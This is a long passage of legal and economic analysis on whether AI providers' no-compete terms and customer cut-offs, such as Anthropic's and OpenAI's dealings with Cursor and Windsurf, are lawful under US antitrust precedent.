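Some providers also restrict access based on who owns the customer. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused companies more than half owned by shareholders from regions it does not serve, such as China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified who falls under its regional restrictions in a policy that took effect on November 12, 2026. Such a rule at least lets founders know in advance which investors would make their startup ineligible for Claude.

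Anthropic's treatment of rivals is much less predictable. It blocked xAI's use of Claude in January, yet in August it promised more computing power to Cursor, which by then had the same parent company as xAI. Cursor may have negotiated its own terms, but Anthropic also has a reason to accommodate it because of a wider partnership with SpaceX. A smaller developer with a competing tool and no such partnership cannot infer from Cursor's treatment that Anthropic will not restrict its access.

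### How easily customers switched

Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, which is the most useful figure on Cursor's dependence on them. If that is right, most users would hardly have noticed the cut-off. However, Truell had reason to play down the loss, and traffic is an imperfect measure of it. A programmer may send 95 routine requests to a cheap model and five difficult ones to an OpenAI model, and losing those five would matter more than their number suggests.

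The same figure for Claude would almost certainly have been much higher a year or two earlier, since Cursor was then Anthropic's largest customer. Cursor reduced its exposure by developing its own model and offering many others. This is evidence of what a company can do with a lot of money and years to prepare, but Windsurf had only days.

A developer switching models can usually redirect its product's requests to another company's API within hours or days, but rewriting the product's instructions for the new model and testing the results takes longer. For a product with many users, the hardest part can be buying enough capacity. Windsurf, for example, could get Claude from other hosts, but not enough of it. Anthropic's offer of more computing power was therefore valuable to Cursor even though Cursor's product already included Claude.

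Users could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor without Cursor's contract, by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. A personal key cannot reproduce several of Cursor's most convenient features, though, because they depend on access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). Direct payment would also have suited OpenAI, which would have kept the revenue and dealt with the programmers directly.

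There is little sign that the cut-offs raised prices. Windsurf lowered the price of an alternative model to make it more attractive. Cursor's new plans charged extra for Claude because SpaceX owned both Cursor and Grok, and Anthropic had withdrawn nothing. Quality was more at risk. Under OpenAI's plan, Cursor's users would have missed every new OpenAI model from the day of the notice, although the old ones kept working. Because new models appear every few months, withholding the next one can do much of the damage of a cut-off without visibly interrupting service.

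Both Windsurf and Cursor found another supplier quickly because a rival provider gained by stepping in. When Windsurf lost Claude, it steered users to Gemini, and when OpenAI turned against Cursor, Anthropic supported it. But few companies could step in. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held nearly 90% of the market for large business customers at the end of 2025, with Anthropic alone at 40%. All three now sell coding tools, so they could all have the same reason to refuse to supply an independent toolmaker, though so far they have preferred to take each other's customers.

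These episodes are also a poor guide to what happens to small developers. All four customers were large enough to attract press coverage, and Cursor had a negotiated contract that gave it 76 days. A two-person startup on Anthropic's standard terms is entitled to 30 days at most. It could probably connect its product to another model in that time, but if customers had chosen the product because it ran on Claude, some would leave, and few people outside the company would hear about it.

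## Is a ban on competing products an unlawful agreement in the United States?

A ban on competing products is probably not an unlawful agreement on the facts at the end of 2026, although Anthropic's ban is more open to challenge than the others. A developer who challenged it under section 1 of the Sherman Act could probably show that the ban is an agreement and that Anthropic has a large share of model sales. Showing harm to competition would be much harder, because the developer could still buy models from OpenAI and Google, whose bans don't cover applications. The law firm WSGR finds that few court decisions directly address how AI affects antitrust analysis, so a judge would have to reason from older cases about phones, moving vans, coal and petrol.

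### A standard form is still a contract

A provider could argue that clicking to accept its standard terms does not create an agreement under section 1. Apple won at trial with a version of this argument. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, wanted to sell games on iPhones through its own store, and Apple's developer agreement forbade that. The trial judge reasoned that section 1 did not cover a contract that Apple wrote alone and that developers could only accept or refuse.

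The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that reasoning in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), as the U.S. Department of Justice had urged. Section 1 applies to "every contract" that unreasonably restrains trade, and the judges cited antitrust cases in which one side had reluctantly accepted the other's terms. They also said that exempting standard forms would leave customers without a claim against firms that have market power but no monopoly, because section 2 does not reach those firms. AI providers may well be in that position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, where federal trial judges must follow the ruling.

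It helps only against the clause. When Anthropic withdrew Claude from Windsurf, it did not publicly rely on any contract term, and a supplier that simply stops selling acts alone. A developer in Windsurf's position would probably have to sue under section 2, which gives suppliers much more freedom.

### Supplier and rival at once

Once a court accepts that the ban is an agreement, it has to decide which standard to judge it by. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), the majority explained that typically only horizontal restraints are unlawful per se, meaning without any study of their effects. Courts analyze nearly every vertical restraint more fully.

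Anthropic both supplies Cursor and competes with it. If Anthropic paid Cursor to stop selling coding tools, a court would almost certainly hold the deal illegal per se. The ban is much less restrictive, since Cursor may still sell a coding tool that it builds without Claude.

Epic and Apple had the same double relationship. Apple supplied Epic with access to iPhones, and Epic wanted to run a store that would compete with Apple's. Both sides nevertheless agreed that the fuller analysis applied, and the judges treated Apple's terms as limits on how apps reach Apple's own devices. ChatGPT subscribers rely more heavily on such a relationship in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. They describe OpenAI as Microsoft's "horizontal competitor" and allege that Microsoft used an exclusivity clause in the two companies' computing deal to restrict OpenAI's output while Microsoft prepared its own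 products.

Even a horizontal restraint can escape per se condemnation if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a legitimate deal and goes no further than the deal reasonably needs. The idea goes back to *Addyston Pipe* (1898), in which six makers of iron pipe had rigged their bids and argued that their prices were fair. Judge William Howard Taft ruled against them because their agreement had no purpose except to suppress competition. He contrasted it with promises that accompany lawful contracts, such as a buyer's promise not to use the property it buys to compete with the business the seller keeps. An AI provider's no-compete clause closely resembles that promise.

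*Rothery Storage* (1986) is closer still. Atlas Van Lines used local moving companies as agents to carry out long-distance moves under its name. Some also ran long-distance moves on their own account while benefiting from Atlas's equipment, training and reputation. Atlas told them to stop being its agents or transfer that business to separate companies, which could not use its name or facilities. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the policy. Like Anthropic, Atlas let its partners compete as long as they did so without its help. But Atlas had only about 6% of the market, and its agents knew exactly which business the policy covered.

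The Ninth Circuit applied the doctrine again in 2021, in a dispute between two agencies that place travelling nurses in hospitals. AMN had hired Aya to help fill its clients' vacancies, under a contract that barred Aya from recruiting AMN's staff. Aya began recruiting them in 2015, and AMN temporarily cut off its access to AMN's platform (Justia, *Aya Healthcare Services, Inc. v. AMN Healthcare, Inc*, 2021). Aya sued and lost. Judge Smith's opinion held that the clause was ancillary to the agencies' collaboration and a reasonable restraint. Under the test, as Troutman (2021) describes it, a restraint must be secondary to a separate lawful deal and reasonably necessary for that deal to deliver its benefits to competition.

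An AI provider easily meets the first requirement, because it is selling access to a useful model and the ban is a side term. The second is harder for Anthropic. Providers would plausibly sell less access, or charge more for it, if every buyer could use the answers to train a copy. It is less plausible that they need to ban competing applications, because OpenAI and Google sell access without such a ban, and Anthropic itself sells Claude to Cursor. A court could reject this defence and still treat the ban as vertical. The rule of reason would then apply, as it would if the defence succeeded.

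### The three steps

Under the rule of reason, a court examines a restraint's actual effect on competition. The U.S. Supreme Court described three steps in the American Express case. The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint substantially harms competition and, through it, consumers in a particular market. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could reasonably achieve the same benefit with less harm to competition.

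Most of these cases end at the first step, as the American Express case did. The company forbade shops that accepted its cards to steer customers towards cards with lower fees. The government proved that shops paid higher fees, but it lost because the court also counted the effect on cardholders, who received rewards. The court noted that card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. A model provider sells access to developers, who then sell their own products, so a court would have less reason to balance the effects on two groups of customers.

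The growth in output would be a bigger problem for a developer challenging the ban. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies' annualised spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. Coding tools from companies other than the leading AI labs grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, but the labs' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion. By these figures, everyone else's market share fell from about 77% to 29%. The developer would certainly show a judge that fall. It is weak evidence against the ban, though, because customers may have moved to the labs' tools for better quality or lower prices, and Anthropic kept supplying the largest independent toolmaker throughout.

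A plaintiff can also rely on evidence other than falling output. In *Epic*, the Ninth Circuit accepted evidence that Apple had for years charged a commission above the competitive level and earned operating margins of more than 75% on its store. Anthropic's adjusted margin is far lower, at 11% across a fast-growing company, though a court would want the figures for model sales alone.

The plaintiff can also prove harm indirectly, by showing that the defendant has market power and offering some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Apple had between 52% and 57% of sales in mobile games, and newcomers faced high barriers to entry. The judges did not require an elaborate economic study as well. It was enough that would-be rivals could have offered iPhone users alternatives. The trial judge had found an example of such competition on personal computers, where the game store Steam cut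 its commission from 30% to 20% after Epic entered.

At the second step, providers would argue that their bans prevent copying or protect safety. *Epic* would give them some support, because the Ninth Circuit treats wanting to profit from one's own intellectual property as a legitimate reason in principle. The trial judge accepted that Apple deserved some payment for its technology, but not that this justified a rate of 30%. A court might similarly accept that Anthropic deserves a return on Claude without accepting that it needs a ban on every competing product to get one.

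Anthropic's broad wording would hurt its case most at the third step. A less restrictive alternative is already in use, because OpenAI and Google ban competing models but allow competing applications. If Anthropic's reason for the ban is that customers might distil Claude, a ban on competing models alone would address that and still let developers use Claude to write coding tools.

But plaintiffs often fail here too. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes won their challenge to limits on education-related benefits, but the Supreme Court stressed that the law does not require businesses to use the least restrictive means. The Ninth Circuit requires plaintiffs to show an alternative that is "virtually as effective" and does not significantly raise costs. Epic proposed the system Apple uses on Mac computers, where users can install software from anywhere and Apple scans it for malware.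 Epic lost because that system had no human reviewers, who catch things a scan misses. With evidence, Anthropic could similarly argue that a customer building a rival coding tool learns things about Claude that help it build a rival model, and that a narrower ban would not prevent this.

If the plaintiff fails at the third step, the Ninth Circuit adds a fourth, in which the judge weighs the harms against the benefits. The trial judge in *Epic* skipped this step, but the appeals court found that the omission made no difference.

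### Whose market shares?

The Supreme Court has said that vertical restraints often pose no risk to competition unless the firm imposing them has market power, which a court cannot assess without defining the market. The best-known market share figures for AI models come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Its 2025 annual report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo asked 495 people who make AI decisions at American companies what share of their work went to each model, weighted the answers by how much each company used the models, and checked the results against published financial figures where it could.

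These are shares of spending on access to models through APIs, which Tully and colleagues put at $12.5 billion. Brookings applied them to $37 billion, but that total also includes $19 billion of applications, $4 billion of infrastructure for training models and $1.5 billion of other AI infrastructure. It leaves out chips, AI features inside existing software, and payments to companies that run models for others, which is a common way to use open-weight models. Anthropic's 40% share was therefore worth about $5 billion, compared with the almost $15 billion implied by Brookings' reading.

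For 2026, Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, a combined 95%. Its report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo also reports that the three labs receive 69% of companies' AI spending, a different measure that includes the labs' applications.

Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found a different leader. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for the firm and put OpenAI's share of those companies' spending at about 56%, only weeks after Menlo had put it at 27%. Part of the gap comes from their sample, which left out the AI coding startups that buy a lot of Claude. It is still awkward that each firm found the company it had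 invested in to be ahead. In a trial, both sides would hire economists to obtain the providers' actual sales figures.

If Menlo's 2026 figure is right, Anthropic has about the share that counted against Apple, but Apple's position was more stable. Apple had kept its share for the three years in evidence and its commission for longer. Anthropic's share was 12% in 2023, OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, and Google lost more than half of its share in the following year. Firms can gain and lose customers quickly in this market, which suggests that a leading provider would have trouble raising prices for long.

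A developer could ask the court to consider a smaller market. A toolmaker, for example, would want to define the market as models for writing software, because Tully and colleagues estimated Anthropic's share of it at 54% in 2025, when its overall share was 40%. The smallest possible market would be Claude alone. Epic argued something similar when it claimed that iPhone apps were a market in themselves. It failed because it could not show that iPhone buyers were unaware of Apple's restrictions, and the court would also have required proof of significant switching costs. Developers can read Anthropic's terms before they sign, and many could change models within weeks. But they have an argument that Epic lacked, because Anthropic's ban grows whenever the company launches a product, and the judges accepted that a customer cannot knowingly agree to a restriction that did not exist at the time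 of purchase.

### How courts measure foreclosure

Besides market power, the plaintiff must show that the ban harms competition. The closest comparison is the law on exclusive dealing, which usually concerns a customer who promises to buy only from one supplier. Courts ask how much of the market such contracts close off to the supplier's rivals.

The leading case is *Tampa Electric* (1961). A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out and argued that the contract was illegal. The lower courts agreed because they counted only the coal burned in peninsular Florida, where this contract made up a large share. The Supreme Court instead considered everywhere the company could practically buy coal. Hundreds of producers in and around the Appalachians could have supplied the station, and its needs came to less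 than 1% of what they produced, so the Court held that the contract was lawful despite its length.

The Supreme Court set no threshold, but later courts have given rough ones. In the government's case against Microsoft (2001), the appeals court in Washington said that a section 1 claim usually requires roughly 40% or 50% of the market to be closed to rivals. The appeals court in Boston (2004) doubted that foreclosure below 30% or 40% was a concern. Courts also consider how easily the parties can leave. In *Omega v. Gilbarco* (1997), the Ninth Circuit upheld exclusive contracts that covered 38% of sales of petrol-station equipment, partly because distributors could end them on 60 days' notice.

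AI providers' bans instead cut rival applications off from a supplier. OpenAI can still sell to Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic does not make them promise to buy only Claude. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, calls denying competitors access to supplies input foreclosure. The natural way to adapt the test is to ask how much of the supply of models the ban closes to a barred developer, though courts developed their thresholds for a different kind of contract.

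### How much supply does a ban close?

Suppose a startup wants to use AI to build a coding tool. A ban by Anthropic alone would cut it off from 40% of supply on Menlo's 2025 figures, and 55% on the 2026 figures. If OpenAI and Google banned it too, the three bans together would cut it off from 95%, and most of the remaining supply would be open-weight models.

However, only Anthropic's ban is worded to cover such a tool, so the other two bans do not limit the startup's supply. The share of supply closed to the startup today is 55%, which is above the courts' rough thresholds. For a legal research tool, the share is also 55% if Anthropic sells a competing tool, and zero if it does not.

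For a company training its own foundation model, all three bans apply and the figure is 95%. But that figure doesn't measure access to what such a company mainly needs, which is chips, data and engineers. Answers from a rival's model are a shortcut for it, whereas a company making coding tools can hardly do without a model. xAI lost its access to Claude and still produced a new coding model within months, with Cursor's help. The 95% would matter more if nobody could train a competitive model without help from an existing one.

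Open-weight models complicate the count for both companies. They account for 4% of businesses' spending on models but 19% of use, measured in tokens. The difference comes from the price, which 岳 gives as an average of 13 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and about 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, if a business used 100 million tokens, the 19 million from open-weight models would cost $2.47 and the 81 million from closed models $56.70, so open-weight models would make up about 4% of the bill.

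| Who bars the developer | 2025, by spending | 2026, by spending | 2026, by tokens | 2026, closed models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% | 26% | 32% |
| Google | 21% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% | 46% | 57% |
| All three | 88% | 95% | 80% | 99% |

The table shows the share of supply that each ban would close off if it covered the developer's product. The token column assumes that every closed model costs the same per token. Anthropic's models are probably more expensive than average, so its true share is likely below 46%.

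Counting tokens lowers the figures but doesn't change the result much. The result could change completely, however, because sales understate how much open-weight models can supply. A developer needs Anthropic's agreement to use Claude, but anyone who rents the machines can run as many copies of Kimi as they like. In *Tampa Electric*, the Supreme Court looked at where the buyer could turn, and a developer can turn to open-weight models for all its needs. If a court decided that open-weight models were good enough substitutes, even a ban by all three American providers would leave plenty of supply open.

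It is disputed whether open-weight models are good enough to replace closed ones. Customers still choose closed models for 81% of their tokens at more than five times the price, so many evidently think the difference in quality is worth paying for. But Cursor built its Composer model on Kimi, an open-weight model, and competes with Claude Code. Politics may matter as much as quality, because a developer whose customers refuse Chinese technology would have much less to choose from. Chinese companies receive 89% of what American companies spend on open-weight models, with 61% going to Kimi alone. The main American option, Meta's Llama, receives 7%.

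A developer that loses access to 55% of supply also doesn't necessarily lose 55% of its ability to compete. Once a power station has bought its coal from one supplier, other suppliers have lost that sale. A model, by contrast, can serve many developers at once, and those Anthropic turns away can buy more from OpenAI or Google if those companies have computing power to spare. Windsurf's trouble getting enough Claude shows that this is not guaranteed. But Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies already used or were testing three or more families of models, so most of them would already have some experience with an alternative.

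A developer suing Anthropic today would therefore have a fairly high foreclosure figure but a weak account of the harm. Its case would be stronger with evidence about a particular product, for example that programmers strongly prefer tools that run on Claude and that the ban kept several good ones from being built. Such evidence is hard to find because sales figures don't include products that startups decided not to build after reading the terms.

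### When every provider has the same ban

Each provider could answer that its own ban closes only part of the market. The Supreme Court faced that argument in *Standard Stations* (1949). Standard Oil of California had contracts requiring nearly 6,000 independent petrol stations in the western states to buy all their petrol from it. The contracts covered only 6.7% of the petrol sold in the region, far below the thresholds that later courts have used. But Standard's main competitors had similar contracts, and almost no station sold more than one company's petrol. The court held the contracts unlawful, observing that the established companies could keep newcomers out "collectively, even though not collusively."

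The theory fits AI providers well because a plaintiff need not prove that they conspired. The case has two weaknesses as a precedent. The court decided it under section 3 of the Clayton Act, which is easier to breach than section 1 but covers only goods, and access to a model through an API is almost certainly a service. Judges have also become more sceptical of the theory since then. In *Paddock v. Chicago Tribune* (1996), a suburban newspaper complained that it could not buy the best news services because two larger papers held exclusive rights to them. It lost, largely because those contracts were short and it could bid for the rights when they ended. An AI developer has less opportunity to do this because the standard terms offer no way to bid for permission to compete with Anthropic, though a customer as large as Cursor may be able to negotiate it.

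For now, the providers' bans match only in barring competing models, and the providers can argue that this closes off a shortcut to building one. OpenAI and Google could extend their bans to competing applications in about a month, which would raise the share of supply closed to an independent coding tool from 55% to 95%. *Standard Stations* would then be one of the tool developer's best precedents, and the providers' best response would be to point to open-weight models.

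## May a platform refuse rivals, or set conditions on them?

In the United States, even a monopolist may generally refuse to supply a rival. It runs a much greater legal risk if it supplies customers only on condition that they not deal with its rivals. The closest precedent for the AI providers' bans is a 2013 Facebook rule that forbade developers to use its tools to promote copies of its main products. Federal judges found that rule lawful, but they never decided whether Facebook acted lawfully when it cut off apps it was already serving. An AI provider would do much the same if it launched a rival to a customer's product and then enforced its ban against that customer.

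Most of these cases fall under section 2 of the Sherman Act, so the plaintiff also had to show that the defendant had a monopoly or was close to getting one.

### The right to refuse

In 1919 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose its dealers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. The government had prosecuted Colgate for refusing to sell its soap and toiletries to shops that charged less than its recommended prices, but had not alleged that the shops agreed to those prices. The court limited this freedom to companies without a "purpose to create or maintain a monopoly," which left open what a monopolist may do.

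The court largely answered that question in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 telecommunications law required Verizon to let competing phone companies use its local network. Verizon filled some of their orders late, after its own customers' orders, and did not fill others at all. A law firm that bought its phone service from a competitor sued under section 2 and lost. The court held that the 1996 law required Verizon to share its network, but antitrust law did not.

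In *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc.* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained the reasons for this approach. A company has less reason to build something valuable if it must share it with competitors, and the competitors have less reason to build their own. Judges are also poorly equipped to run a supply relationship. If a court ordered Anthropic to sell Claude to a rival toolmaker, it would have to decide the price per token, how much computing power to reserve and how soon the toolmaker should get each new model. Finally, regular dealings between competitors give them opportunities to collude. Boasberg accepted that a refusal can harm competition, but courts protect refusals because they expect forced sharing to do more harm.

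This approach also protects a company that gives a rival poor service or charges it high prices. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much to use its lines, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not make a profit. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell them the lines, and they had not shown that its retail prices were unlawfully low. Cursor could have made almost the same complaint about paying retail prices for Claude while Anthropic sold Claude Code cheaply, but it would have had to show that Anthropic was selling Claude Code below cost and was likely to recover the losses later by charging more.

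### The ski resort exception

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with Highlands, which owned the fourth. Highlands tried to recreate the ticket and even offered to buy the company's tickets at full retail price, but the company refused. Highlands' share of Aspen's skiers fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands because the jury could reasonably conclude that the company had given up sales and goodwill to hurt a smaller rival.

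Later courts have kept the exception narrow, and in *Trinko* the Supreme Court placed it "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. According to Boasberg's opinion, a plaintiff must show that the monopolist previously dealt with the rival by choice, and presumably at a profit, and that it still sells the same product to similar customers. The plaintiff must also show that the monopolist gave up short-term profit to exclude the rival. The Ninth Circuit requires exclusion to be the "only conceivable rationale or purpose" for the refusal, which is hard to prove because a monopolist can usually offer another reason.

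The technology think tank ITIF argued in its *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022) that the exception "has always stood on shaky ground" and that lower courts were right not to extend it. However, a federal judge in Rhode Island concluded in 2018 that *Trinko* had not narrowed the exception.

### When the monopolist controls its customers' other business

The *Lorain Journal* dominated advertising in Lorain, Ohio. When a radio station opened nearby, the newspaper refused to sell space to local businesses that also advertised on the station. Most needed to advertise in the newspaper, so they stayed off the radio. The Supreme Court held in 1951 that the newspaper had violated section 2.

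The newspaper could probably have refused to print the radio station's own advertisements. It broke the law by using advertisers' dependence on the newspaper to take customers away from the station. The station could not fix this by improving its programmes or cutting its prices, because an advertiser who preferred the station still risked losing access to the newspaper.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later used the term conditional dealing for any offer of access that requires the other side not to compete. Boasberg rejected that definition as too broad, because a company can describe every refusal to supply a competitor that way. In his view, courts treat a condition more strictly when it interferes with relations between a rival and third parties. The usual examples are exclusive dealing and tying. In tying, a seller makes customers take a second product to get the one they want.

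### Microsoft's terms

The government's case against Microsoft shows how strict courts can be with a monopolist's contract terms. In the late 1990s, Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible chips. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because developers could write programs for the browser that would run on any operating system, which would give people less reason to buy Windows.

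Microsoft's licences barred computer makers from removing icons, folders or Start menu entries from Windows, changing what appeared when a new computer first started, or otherwise altering the desktop. Computer makers therefore could not remove the visible ways to open Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. They could still add Netscape, but few wanted to support two browsers and answer calls from confused customers.

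Microsoft also gave dozens of software developers early versions of Windows and technical help. In return, the developers used Internet Explorer as the default for displaying web-based parts of their programs. Some also agreed to use Microsoft's version of Java, a technology for writing programs that run on different operating systems.

The full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in 2001 that nearly all of these terms violated section 2. It allowed Microsoft to stop computer makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop with another interface, because that would drastically change Microsoft's copyrighted work. But it rejected the broader argument that copyright let Microsoft license Windows on any terms it liked, comparing this to a claim that the owner of a baseball bat could never be liable for how he used it. Microsoft said its exclusive deals were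 meant to keep developers focused on Windows, but the court held that wanting to preserve its position in operating systems did not justify them.

The court also said that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate section 2 even if they close off less of the market than a section 1 claim usually requires, but it threw out the trial judge's order to split Microsoft in two.

Microsoft's restrictions on computer makers applied only to its own product, but it still lost because its terms kept a rival's product away from users and so protected its monopoly. A supplier therefore cannot always defend a term by pointing out that it leaves customers free elsewhere.

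### Facebook's rule against copies

Facebook let outside developers connect their apps and websites to its network through a free set of tools called Facebook Platform. One tool let users find their Facebook friends inside another app, so someone who installed a chess app could see which friends already played. By May 2013, more than 10 million apps and websites had connected to Facebook. Developers got new users, and Facebook got more activity and a lot of data.

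Facebook at first welcomed competing apps, then restricted them. In July 2011 it barred apps that ran inside its website from linking to, promoting or integrating with apps on competing social platforms. In 2012 it barred developers from exporting its user data to competing social networks without permission. In 2013 it also required developers to get permission before using Facebook Platform to promote, or export user data to, a product that "replicates a core Facebook product or service."

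The FTC alleged that Facebook blocked the video app Vine within hours of its launch in 2013 and cut off several messaging apps at once that August. Circle, a local social network, gained 600,000 to 800,000 users a day while it had access to Facebook's tools. After Facebook withdrew that access in December, its daily gain fell almost to zero. Facebook dropped the rule in December 2018.

The FTC sued Facebook on December 9, 2020. The same day, 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam filed a separate suit. Both suits also challenged Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook asked the court to dismiss them before trial, so the judges assumed the allegations were true and decided only whether they amounted to a violation for which the plaintiffs could get a remedy.

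Boasberg found the 2013 rule lawful in both cases. He reasoned that if a monopolist may refuse to help a competitor, it may also announce that it will refuse. The FTC argued that the rule discouraged developers from adding features that might compete with Facebook, and he replied that Facebook had no duty to avoid discouraging them. An AI developer would get the same answer in a section 2 case if it argued that a provider's ban stops startups from building good products, even if that were true.

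The states appealed, and in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), the D.C. Circuit agreed with Boasberg. (Facebook's parent company had by then become Meta.) The states had quoted the rule as forbidding applications that replicate Facebook's core functionality. The judges called this misleading because the full text barred developers only from using Facebook's own Platform to replicate it. They wrote that treating such a rule as unlawful would mean that a dominant firm "must lend its facilities to its potential competitors."

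The Justice Department, supporting the states, argued that Facebook's policies differed fundamentally from a simple refusal to deal. The judges disagreed because the states had complained that rival apps suddenly lost access and were left with broken features, and a simple refusal does the same kind of harm. By that reasoning, it makes little difference whether an AI provider cuts a customer off under a no-compete clause or without giving a reason.

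The cut-offs of particular apps raised a separate issue, because some of those apps had been using Facebook's tools. Boasberg thought some of these cut-offs might meet the conditions of *Aspen Skiing*, but not Vine's, since Facebook had never given Vine access. He did not have to decide, because the FTC had sued under a law that allows injunctions only against violations that are happening or about to happen, and the cut-offs dated from 2013. The FTC tried again with an example from 2016, but Boasberg (2022), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook Inc*, reached the same result and refused to let the agency gather evidence on the subject.

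The D.C. Circuit also held that *Aspen Skiing* did not cover apps with which Facebook had no earlier dealings. The states listed seven apps that Facebook had cut off, and the judges compared these with the 10 million that were connected. They said an injunction would achieve nothing because Facebook had abandoned the rule and the seven companies had closed or changed their business. The point about the injunction concerns the remedy, so it leaves open whether cutting off the apps broke the law.

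The plaintiffs also relied on *Lorain Journal*, mainly against the 2011 rule. Boasberg pointed out that a developer with a personality test on Facebook could offer the same test on Google+, a competing network, as long as the Facebook version did not link to the Google+ version. He compared this to a newspaper that accepted ads from the radio station's customers but did not let the ads mention the station. He wrote that requiring developers to build only for Facebook could plausibly have violated section 2. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the rule left developers free to work with Facebook's competitors. It added that the states had not said what fraction of developers the rule discouraged or why the missing apps mattered to rival networks.

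| Ruling | Facebook's rules for developers | Other issues |
|---|---|---|
| District court, June 2021, FTC's case | The 2013 rule was lawful; some cut-offs might not have been, but they were too old for an injunction | The FTC had not properly alleged monopoly power but could try again |
| District court, January 2022, FTC's case | No injunction, for the same reason | The claims about Instagram and WhatsApp could go ahead |
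| D.C. Circuit, April 2023, states' case | The 2011 and 2013 rules were lawful; no injunction over the seven cut-offs | The states had waited too long to challenge the purchases |
| District court, November 2024, FTC's case | Judgment for Meta without a trial | The claims about the purchases needed a trial |
| District court, November 2025, FTC's case | No decision | Meta did not have a monopoly |

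Boasberg (2024), an order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, ended the FTC's claims about the rules in the trial court. The 2025 trial was about the two purchases, and Boasberg decided it without asking whether they were anticompetitive. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and has about 30% of the time people spend on such apps. Without YouTube, the share would be 54%, which he also considered too low to show a monopoly. The FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, so whether it had one in 2013 did not matter.

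The FTC said on January 20, 2026 that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The appeal was still pending in late August, when the Washington Legal Foundation urged the court to uphold the judgment (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026). The FTC's announcement mentions only the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, so the rulings on the developer rules will probably stand even if the agency wins.

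### Apple's rules for apps

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024 over its rules for iPhone apps, among other things. They allege that Apple has more than 70% of the American market for high-end smartphones and protects it by restricting products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone. One such product is the super app, which contains many small programs for tasks such as shopping and payments. Those programs work much the same on any phone, so a person who relies on them loses less by moving to Android. The government says Apple's rules discouraged developers from offering super apps on the iPhone, partly by limiting how they could display the programs inside. It also objects to a rule that made companies submit each streamed game as a separate app. Apple relaxed that rule shortly before the suit.

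Apple argued that it had only declined to share its technology with rivals, as *Trinko* allows. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case, because the government alleged that Apple had restricted both rival phone makers and the developers it does business with. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

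The super app claim resembles the part of the Facebook case that failed. Facebook's 2011 rule also applied only to apps on its own site, and the states argued that it discouraged apps that would have made it easier to switch networks. The D.C. Circuit faulted the states for not showing how much such apps mattered, whereas the government's complaint describes in detail how Apple's rules keep people on the iPhone. Apple's alleged restrictions were also current or recent, which helps the government. But Neals's decision does not bind judges elsewhere, and the two courts may simply disagree about how far *Trinko* extends.

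### Where the AI bans fit

Anthropic's ban on competing products is very close to Facebook's 2013 rule, and OpenAI's and Google's bans on competing models are narrower. All three leave the customer free to build a competing product with another company's model. In Lorain, by contrast, the newspaper turned away businesses that advertised anywhere else. A section 2 claim against the wording of the bans would therefore probably fail under the reasoning in the Facebook cases.

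Anthropic's rule against duplicating its services goes further, because it may cover work done without Claude. Even so, if Anthropic closed an account under that rule, it would be punishing its own competitor. In *Lorain Journal*, the newspaper punished its competitor's customers, which courts treat more harshly. Anthropic would come much closer to that case if it sold Claude only to software companies that did not also offer GPT or Gemini.

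The ban may have a wider effect in practice than its wording suggests. Suppose a software company's 40 programmers all write code with Claude, and five of them are working on a product that competes with Anthropic's. The company must give those five a different tool and make sure nothing the other 35 write with Claude ends up in the product. If that is too difficult, it must drop either Claude or the product. A plaintiff could argue that the ban therefore restricts the whole business. The Facebook cases offer little support for this argument, since Facebook's rule also forced some companies to choose between its tools and their own plans.

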